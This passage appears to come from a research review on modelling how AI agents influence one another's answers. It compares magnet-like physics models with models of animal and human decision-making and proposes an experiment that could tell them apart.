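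Agents that exchange arguments can also resemble a magnet, in that each responds to the current state of the others and not to their earlier states. In the communities that El and colleagues studied, each agent's inbox held only the latest round of messages, so a rule based on current opinions had a good chance of working. They point out that practical systems can have the same structure, such as Mixture-of-Agents, in which every agent reads what all the agents wrote in the previous round.

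It is still unclear whether living or non-living systems are the better precedent for agents with long memories and conflicting goals. Economists' theory of retaliation between firms is based on living systems, but it can't be used to predict which price a pair of agents will reach. The minority game gives more exact predictions about competition, but its players can't talk, make promises or recognise one another.

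### The missing comparison

No study seems to have directly tested models from physics against models of animal or human behaviour on the same AI data. El and colleagues compared their magnet-like rule only with simpler ones, such as a response to the group's average. Itkin varied the information that a fitted rule could use. Neither study included a model from research on animals or people. Bin Tareaf ran models of human players in the same games as the language models, but did not fit the models of human players to the agents' choices and included no model from physics.

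El and colleagues have published their data, so others could make the comparison. The difficulty is that a model of animals and a model of atoms can be the same formula. In 2011 Alfonso Pérez-Escudero and Gonzalo de Polavieja derived a rule for animals that treat one another's choices as evidence. Suppose a fish is choosing between two places, A and B. It starts with odds of 1 to a that A is better, multiplies them by s for each fish that has gone to A, and divides them by s for each that has gone to B. If m fish chose A and n chose B, it goes to A with probability

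1 / (1 + a × s^(−(m − n))).

If s = e^(2J/T) and a = e^(−2H/T), this is exactly the probability that an atom in a magnet points up, so a good fit to this curve can't show whether an AI agent is more like a fish or an atom.

The comparison therefore needs a situation in which the two kinds of model make different predictions. For example, an agent could have two neighbours that support opposite answers, where one neighbour has been right in every earlier round and the other has always been wrong. In a magnet-like model that uses only current opinions and weights both neighbours equally, they would cancel out. A model of people who track reputations would give the reliable neighbour more weight. Researchers could fit both models to some groups and test which better predicts the final answers of new groups.
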